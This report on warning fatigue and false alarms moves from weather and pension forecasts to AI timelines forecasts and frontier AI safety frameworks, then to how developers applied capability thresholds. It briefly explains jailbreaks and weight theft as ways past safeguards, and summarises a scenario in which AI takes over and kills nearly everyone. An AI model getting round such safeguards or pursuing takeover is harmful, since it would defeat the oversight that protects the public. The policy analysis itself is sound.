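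Speed may also have reduced quality. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the 1990 waste rules because they let companies dilute certain wastes that should have been treated. Haste may not have caused that mistake, but research on medicines also suggests that deadlines can reduce quality. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), found that US drug approvals cluster just before the official review deadline, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Government analysts had disputed an earlier version of the finding.

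## Do repeated or postponed warnings stop people from listening?

People who have watched Congress move dates and cancel penalties for decades have some reason to ignore the next warning. This is usually called the cry wolf effect, after the fable of a shepherd boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared. But people can stop acting on warnings for at least three reasons. After false alarms, they may stop believing whoever issues them (disbelief). They may accept the forecast but expect a rescue because one has always come before (complacency). Or they may expect a disaster and think nothing can prevent it (fatalism).

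Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Better forecasts reduce disbelief but not complacency, and a more frightening message may reduce complacency but encourage fatalism. Most of the research is about disbelief, and much of it comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and anyone can check afterwards whether they came true.

### False alarms in experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early work. In the experiments he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), volunteers waited for an electric shock, learned that it was cancelled, and then faced the same threat again. They reacted with less fear the second time. In one version, three warnings came in a row over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any time before the shock was due. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. But these volunteers could not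 check the threat for themselves, unlike someone who can look out of the window or turn on the news.

In a later experiment with a more realistic choice, LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked 388 students to keep a town's roads free of ice for 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting therefore saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20 percent, since 20 percent of $5,000 is $1,000. A computer adviser that followed this rule perfectly recommended salt on 45 nights, and the roads did not freeze on 29 of them. The best available advice therefore had a false alarm rate of 64 percent.

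LeClerc then changed the adviser's rule for different groups and also told some of them the probability of freezing. In the last two columns, a score above 1 means that people's decisions matched the advice more often than the decisions of a group that received no advice.

| Adviser recommends salt when the chance of freezing is at least | False alarm rate | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
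|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 68 percent | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20 percent | 64 percent | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30 percent | 60 percent | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40 percent | 53 percent | 0.99 | 1.00 |

People followed the adviser less when it recommended salt at the slightest risk. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) presented this as the first evidence from a controlled experiment that false alarms affect weather decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

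But having the adviser wait for a higher probability before raising the alarm did not help. People complied no more with a 30 percent threshold than with a 20 percent one, and at 40 percent the advice had no influence. Telling people the probability worked better. With the 20 percent threshold, it raised compliance and cut the average expected cost of people's decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night.

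*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports that in a similar game, too, more people took precautions when given probabilities than when given a flat recommendation. A flat recommendation sounds certain, so it loses more credibility when nothing happens. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two possibilities: the forecaster's figure is right, or the true chance is only 1 percent. If the forecaster says 95 percent and nothing happens, the listener should now think there is only a 5 percent chance that the figure was right, compared with 45 percent if the forecaster had said 20 percent.

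Stating a forecast as a probability does not fully protect the forecaster's credibility after a false alarm. In an experiment reported in *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025), farmers who received probabilistic weather forecasts came to see them as less accurate after false alarms.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with higher and lower false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal. They also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. They concluded that the National Weather Service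 could not save lives simply by raising or lowering its threshold for issuing warnings.

Surveys of how people respond to tornado warnings have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) questioned people in counties that had recently had warnings and found that the odds of a resident taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower where the county's false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarm rate and what its residents did. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter.

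Hurricane research has also found little effect from false alarms. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered the coast to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and then for Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports interviews with coastal residents less than two weeks after Fran. Although Bertha had been a false alarm for them, 60 percent left for Fran, compared with 42 percent for Bertha. Fran was the stronger storm, which probably explains the increase. Of the people who said they would not leave for a future hurricane, only a few blamed false alarms, and 81 percent had stayed home both times.

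Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers interpret the same result. Lim and colleagues list LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment as evidence against a cry wolf effect, because lowering the false alarm rate did not improve compliance. LeClerc and Joslyn emphasised that raising the rate reduced compliance. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they suggest that small changes in the number of false alarms matter little unless warnings were already too frequent.

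The field studies also measure different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while the surveys relied on what people said they had done. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people's impressions of the false alarm rate did not match the actual rate, and more than 60 percent thought their area had few or no false alarms. Simmons and Sutter controlled for tornado strength and frequency, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that nobody measured. Nearly a third of the participants in Lim and colleagues' survey lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so there was less variation to study.

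The type of hazard probably also matters. People have only minutes to decide what to do when a tornado approaches, so they have to rely on the siren. A hurricane takes days to arrive, and Dow's interviewees used the time to study its path and strength themselves. Many trusted the Weather Channel more than their governor. False alarms had not stopped people from fearing hurricanes, but Dow reported that official advice had lost credibility, perhaps because people could compare it with other sources.

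Repeated false alarms may slow people's response even if they still take warnings seriously. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure has sounded by mistake many times. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she admitted this was "probably not the right decision". Even a short delay leaves people less time to reach safety, including when everyone eventually leaves.

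### Expecting a rescue

People may believe a trustees' report and still do nothing, because Medicare's hospital fund has outlasted dozens of forecasts that it would run out. Doing nothing is often sensible, since the forecasts assume that the law won't change. But it is dangerous to assume that a rescue will come on time, because the timing has depended partly on luck, as it did in 1983.

How people remember a narrow escape affects what they do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions if they saw a past hurricane as having done no harm, and more if they saw it as having almost done harm. Voters could see Congress's record on Social Security either way. They might remember that the retirement fund has never missed a payment, or that in 1983 it came within about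 ten weeks of missing one.

People can also respond to a warning by protecting themselves without helping to solve the problem. In *Does Media Coverage of the Social Security Trust Fund Affect Claiming, Saving*, Quinby and Wettstein (2021) showed 3,118 Americans a short news item about Social Security. All of them read that the trust fund would run out in 2034 and that income would then cover about three-quarters of benefits. The versions differed only in the headline, which was repeated as the first sentence. The control group's headline mentioned a "long-term financing shortfall" but not the trust fund.

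On average, the control group planned to claim their pensions at about 66. People who read that the fund was "headed toward insolvency" planned to claim 1.1 years earlier, and those who read that revenue would cover only 75 percent of benefits planned to claim about 0.7 years earlier. People who read a plain headline about the fund running out planned to claim half a year earlier, but that difference could have been due to chance.

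Claiming earlier permanently lowers the monthly pension, by 30 percent for someone who claims at 62 instead of the full retirement age. Yet none of the headlines led people to plan to save more. Quinby and Wettstein suggest that some workers may claim early because they expect reform to spare people who already receive benefits. If so, these workers believe the warning and are trying to start their benefits before the reform takes effect.

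The effect was limited to people aged 25 to 54, who would reach full retirement age after the fund ran out. Those aged 55 to 61 did not change their plans. The experiment measured what people intended just after reading one article, so it cannot show whether they followed through or would stop reacting if they saw the same headline every year.

### When people think it is too late

The same experiment shows that people can take a warning to be worse than the forecast behind it. Although the article said that three-quarters of benefits would remain, 19 percent of the control group expected to receive no more than a fifth of theirs. In a 2019 Pew survey that Quinby and Wettstein cite, 42 percent of respondents expected to receive nothing. A headline with the 75 percent figure reduced the share of people who expected 40 percent of their benefits or less by nine percentage points. Stating clearly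 what will happen if no one acts can therefore correct some fatalism, although it did not stop people from planning to claim benefits early.

Frightening messages do not usually make people give up. Albarracín and colleagues combined the results of experiments on more than 27,000 people and found that such messages generally worked, according to PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*. They worked especially well when they recommended something people had to do only once, and it also helped to explain how to avoid the threat. Such advice is easier to give in a vaccination campaign than in a warning about a pension system or AI, where the reader can do little alone.

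A failed prediction can even leave people better prepared. In 1990 the business consultant Iben Browning predicted a fifty-fifty chance of a major earthquake in the central United States on 3 December. No such earthquake happened that day, but Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making people in the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. The region is a real earthquake zone, so their preparations remained useful after the date passed.

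### The dispute over climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have faced the same questions. In October 2018 the UN's climate science panel reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners and politicians soon shortened this to the claim that the world had 12 years left.

In *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues urged the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to challenge the 2030 deadline publicly. Warming does more damage with every fraction of a degree, so no single date separates safety from catastrophe. If 2030 passes without a visible collapse, some people may decide that scientists raised a false alarm. Others may decide that it is too late for further emissions cuts to matter, although every cut would still reduce the damage.

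Defenders of dates can answer that governments need something to plan around. After the panel's report, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider its targets, and in June 2019 it wrote a goal of net zero emissions by 2050 into law. But that date is a deadline for finishing a task, not a prediction that disaster will strike in 2050, so an uneventful year will not discredit it.

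For *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 forecasts of environmental catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43 percent of all the forecasts stated no uncertainty about the date, the practice that the weather experiments suggest will hurt a forecaster most. However, Rode and Fischbeck did not measure whether anyone stopped listening. A list like theirs is also bound to make warnings of human extinction look bad, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

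### The pause letter of 2023

AI developers have already had a false alarm of this kind. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. We can infer little from this about later models, which can do far more. The risk can grow with each new model even if several early warnings prove premature.

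In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that received more than 30,000 signatures. It called on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Neither happened. Companies went on to train much more powerful models, and anyone who saw no disaster follow could easily remember the letter as a false alarm. Strictly, it was not one, because the signatories named no date for a catastrophe.

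Whether the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause came too early depends on what the pause was supposed to achieve. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not yet tell at the time what form the risks would take. If that was true of developers generally, a pause would have been premature, because they would not have known which safeguards to build. The signatories could reply that developers could have used the six months to find out.

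Three years later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers now need to slow down, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers also signed a letter in 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI research. So the 2023 letter did not make everyone stop listening. But these employees can see the newest models for themselves, much as coastal residents can follow a hurricane on television. We can infer little from their response about members of the public, who have to take someone's word for it.

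### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known AI forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the story, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027. It then speeds up AI research so much that by the end of the year AI far surpasses people at almost everything. In one ending, companies keep racing, and AI takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down in time.

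The year in the title of AI 2027 was earlier than its authors' central estimate. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, was 2028. That means he thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived by then. The authors later also forecast when there would be an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

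| Date of forecast | What Kokotajlo was forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates earlier after it studied newer models and revised its estimate of how fast AI was learning to do longer tasks. Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder had moved by more than a year in a single quarter, much faster than the 2032 date for Social Security's retirement fund usually moves.

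To a critic, this looks like crying wolf. *AI 2027* put a year in its title and warned that the year might bring the end of humanity, yet within months its authors were giving later dates. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, had dismissed the scenario as fiction from the start. After news reports of the later dates in early 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their estimates had shifted gradually and that some of the confusion came from mixing up forecasters. The group's website had shown results based on Lifland's assumptions, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's, so they changed it to show Kokotajlo's.

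A better defence of forecasters whose dates move back is that they gave a probability distribution rather than a deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening each year, which puts the median between six and seven years away. If three years pass without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median is still between six and seven years away. The date has moved back by three years, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

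This defence has a weakness, because a forecast that can always move is hard to prove wrong. One safeguard is to publish each revision with its reasons, as the AI Futures Project does. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that this kind of openness can reduce scepticism. Another safeguard is to check a forecaster's earlier work. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of AI up to 2026. When its first four years were over, Scott Alexander judged it "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he was not neutral, having helped write *AI 2027*.

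Some of what the scenario described has also happened. It predicted models that could break into computer servers on their own by early 2027, and by December 2026 the AI Security Institute had seen GPT-6 Astra take over a well-defended simulated network. The scenario's central date, March 2027, has not arrived yet, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure. Still, a title with a year in it makes people more likely to do so, and many of them will never read the probabilities.

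Weather research can only suggest how the public will react if 2027 passes quietly. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran an experiment on AI warnings, showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about present harms such as bias. But they did not test how people respond to a second warning after the first has failed.

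In 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed rules that depend on what AI models can do rather than on fixed dates. A passing date cannot discredit such a rule, but the rule can still produce false alarms if models reach the chosen capability level and no harm follows. The road-salting experiment suggests that false alarms will be common even if the level is well chosen, because when precautions are a small burden compared with the harm, the best policy is to act on many warnings that turn out to be false.

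## How do capability thresholds and if-then commitments work?

Under an if-then commitment, a developer must delay release or further training if a model reaches a capability threshold before the promised safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on it. He saw it as a possible compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt such models will ever exist, since the doubters can expect it to require little more than testing. But both groups still have to agree on what to test and which results would count as reaching the threshold, and they may disagree again when the results are unclear.

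### From a threat to a delay

Karnofsky's main example starts with the threat that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make these weapons. The next step is to name the capability that would make this possible, which here is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

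The developer then tests its models at intervals, mostly with tasks much easier than making a weapon. Karnofsky suggests finding out which easy tasks are worth testing by having a human expert play the part of a future AI model. Volunteers attempt harmless laboratory work that resembles weapon-making, and some of them can message the expert for help. Testers can learn from these conversations where advice matters most, and later put the same questions to a real model.

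Someone then has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must deal with two weaknesses. Users can "jailbreak" a model by phrasing requests in a way that gets around its training to refuse. And anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove that training. Karnofsky's version therefore requires that determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

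In a history of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) says that in October 2024 it was planning these layers of protection against misuse: vetting users who needed looser limits, filtering requests and answers in real time, examining conversations more closely afterwards, and quickly fixing any jailbreak it found.

If a developer cannot meet the requirements, Karnofsky's version forbids releasing or even storing the model. In practice, the developer would probably have to stop training once tests showed that the threshold was near, because someone could steal the finished model even if it were never released.

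The commitment can also be useful long before any model reaches the threshold. A company that expects a capability in three years knows its security has to be ready by then. Anthropic reported that its security team and several other teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

### Where to set the threshold

Companies published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended their haste because thorough research might have taken years, but it proposed criteria for choosing better thresholds. The capability should have a plausible way to cause harm and be one that might emerge fairly soon. It should also create a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards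 should be difficult enough to need long preparation, because a developer can adopt easy ones at once.

These criteria exclude some real dangers. AI could help criminals commit fraud on a large scale, for example, but banks would probably improve their defences after the early cases, before the losses became catastrophic. Karnofsky's six candidates were two kinds of help with chemical and biological weapons, two kinds of help with hacking, much cheaper mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research.

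Under the last criterion, the description must be clear enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could run in practice within about a year. In one example, the model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show that it was. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume the model may well have the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

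Limit evals matter because easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Three designs

Anthropic's 2023 policy set up AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic then had to prevent misuse and secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and even a government could do so only at significant expense. It promised to pause the training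 and release of models if necessary to keep these commitments.

The policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval reduced lead time because models could improve more between tests. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in 2025, it grows by about 30 percent in three months and 68 percent in six.

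Anthropic had also wanted a safety buffer, so that its tests would trigger a warning while models were still about a sixfold increase in scale away from the danger, but it admitted that it had no way to predict such a buffer with confidence. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

OpenAI's original 2023 rules let it release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards, and continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these ratings with two thresholds in each of three areas.

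| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
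| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must secure a model that reaches the High threshold while developing it. If the model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. But in 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so the rule was to halt further development until OpenAI itself had specified them.

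The self-improvement threshold also has a timing problem, because OpenAI can confirm a fivefold acceleration only after it has lasted several months. Three months at that pace would bring as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator, which is why it added the test of research skill.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below each of its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert threshold is meant to warn Google if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then works out how close the model is and draws up a response. If it decides the danger is still distant, it may move the alert threshold.

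Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also recommends how securely Google should protect the weights at each level, but lets it accept weaker security if, for example, this matches what other developers do for similar models. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only for releasing the model to outsiders, so Google could train it further without them. OpenAI's Critical rule is stricter on this point.

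### Computing power as a cheaper measure

These capability tests take time and skilled staff, so thresholds like the one in SB 53 use computing power instead. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be at five times the European threshold but only half the American one, although its capabilities would be the same in both places.

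Poor test results cannot disguise how much computing power was used to train a model, but this measure misses much of what makes recent models capable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come after the initial training, from refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power to work out each answer. SB 53 counts the later rounds of training but not the computing power used to produce answers. OpenAI likewise found that advances in reasoning could add new capabilities with less training than before. A model just under a computing threshold may therefore be more dangerous than an older one above it, so the threshold is better used to choose which models to test than to judge which are dangerous.

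### How the designs differ from a trust fund

The table applies the five questions from the start of this report to the three frameworks and to the US retirement fund.

| | Retirement fund | Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Reserves against scheduled benefits | Added risk of catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | What a model can do or help someone do | Mainly added harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
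| Who declares it | Trustees forecast it; the accounts confirm it | Anthropic | OpenAI's internal advisers and leadership | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Default consequence | Income covers only 78 percent of benefits | A pause in release or training until safeguards are ready | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, without adequate safeguards | No outside release until Google finds the remaining risk acceptable |
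| Who can cancel or postpone it | Congress | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| Lead time | About six years from the 2026 forecast | Unknown; tests every three and later six months, with a rough buffer | Unknown; work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to reach a threshold | Unknown; the alert threshold should give some warning |

AI developers have no agreed formula for deciding when a model has reached a threshold, like the one used to project when a trust fund will run out. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal safety group then recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. An if-then commitment may therefore work more like a procedural trigger than the automatic adjustment it resembles in writing, because so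 many decisions come between the test score and the delay.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that companies can come to accept rising danger if they compare each new model with earlier ones. Suppose a novice with only the internet has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon, and each new model adds two percentage points. A company that acts only when a model raises the chance by five points over the previous model would never act, even though the chance would reach 11 percent after five models.

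OpenAI and Google partly avoid this by using fixed baselines, such as the tools available in 2021. But both let competitors' behaviour affect the safeguards they require. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk. This reasoning is sound for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer follows it, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

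There is no official forecast of when a model will reach a threshold. Congress has received annual estimates for Social Security for decades. By contrast, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had decided the night before, after a few days of test results, that it could not rule out a Critical model.

The developer also runs the tests and loses money if the result delays a product, which gives it a reason to stop testing early. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Outside checks are increasing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four independent groups began examining the company's safeguards,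 monitoring and model behaviour from the inside in November 2026.

Finally, a company can rewrite its own trigger more easily than Congress can rewrite a law. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and it promised another revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some rewriting is unavoidable, because nobody in 2023 could have described the right safeguards for the models of 2026, but people outside the company can't easily tell whether a revision corrects the policy or weakens it.

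### What reviewers found in the frameworks

Reviewers who check only whether a framework mentions a subject get a much more favourable picture than those who ask how firm the promise is. METR, a research group that tests AI models, checked only for mentions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It covered 12 companies and found conditions for halting development in eight of the policies and some form of accountability in all 12.

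Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies received between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, with less credit for vague wording such as "we may consider" than for a firm commitment. Two researchers first scored the companies, and two others reviewed the scores.

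| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 percent |
| OpenAI | 33 percent |
| G42 | 24 percent |
| Meta | 21 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 20 percent |
| Median of all 12 | 18 percent |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8 percent |

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means much of the gap comes from companies not making promises that at least one competitor had already made. No company scored more than 50 percent for its commitment to halt development, and eight scored 25 percent or less. Seven scored zero on internal audits. None set a clear numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts.

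The scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a company that breaks detailed promises may score better than one with good practices and a short policy. The ranking also depends on the method. AI Lab Watch, which considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI, where the reviewers worked, had helped G42 write its framework.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared how the three leading companies word their thresholds for hacking. OpenAI's High and Google's critical level describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google's on how much extra harm would follow, so the same model could reach OpenAI's threshold and not Google's. Neither Google nor Anthropic had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking because it postponed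 the decision in 2025 and dropped the category in its 2026 rewrite.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common calculation. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the average damage. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $200 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $450 million, so AI has added $250 million. The result also depends on how the developer releases the model, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are freely available.

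This would give companies and auditors a shared method of calculation, but the inputs are still very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their figures for AI's effect as illustrative. They found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons.

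## What happened when AI models approached or reached the thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to apply their thresholds to real models. Anthropic did so in May 2025 over weapons such as engineered germs, and OpenAI did so in August 2026 over hacking. Neither company's tests gave a clear answer at first, and both companies added safeguards without waiting for one. But Anthropic later withdrew its promise to pause, and no threshold triggered either of the training halts it announced in 2026.

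### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards in its policy. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required ASL-3 for models that reached this threshold and also for models that Anthropic could not yet show were far enough below it.

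Anthropic was ready because it had started preparing early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company expected later models to come closer to the threshold, so it began preparing while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not need ASL-3.

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block help with making weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found jailbreaks. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access and a new limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are so large that stealing them under such a limit would take a long time. If they took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes an hour could leave unnoticed, the theft would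 take more than four days.

But Anthropic had also made its requirements easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the release, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal the weights. In its list of past changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause that. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic would have made it if its defences against insiders had been ready.

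Anthropic had dropped another promise two months earlier. In 2023 it promised that by the time a model reached ASL-3, it would have defined the next level, ASL-4, including tests that would give early warning. This would have guaranteed some lead time, because the company would always have known what to look for next. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that by the time Claude Opus 4 appeared, Anthropic had described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the warning tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had a rigorous process for changing it.

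Nine months of further work did not settle how dangerous the models were. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that the company supported was also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

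### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

Anthropic published these findings in an assessment of what its policy had achieved in two and a half years. It counted the internal pressure to build safeguards as a success, because the need to meet ASL-3 had led it to develop better classifiers at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require developers to publish such documents.

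Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, gives a more detailed account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Stopping jailbreaks required help from many departments. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into products and keep their running costs low. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and companies that resold access to the models had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very similar to the policy, because busy people with other priorities would not all have cooperated.

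Karnofsky is less sure that it was the best use of their time. He worries that the focus on securing the model weights led the company to neglect duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. All this evidence comes from insiders, and nobody can know what would have happened without the policy. But Karnofsky helped design the approach, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

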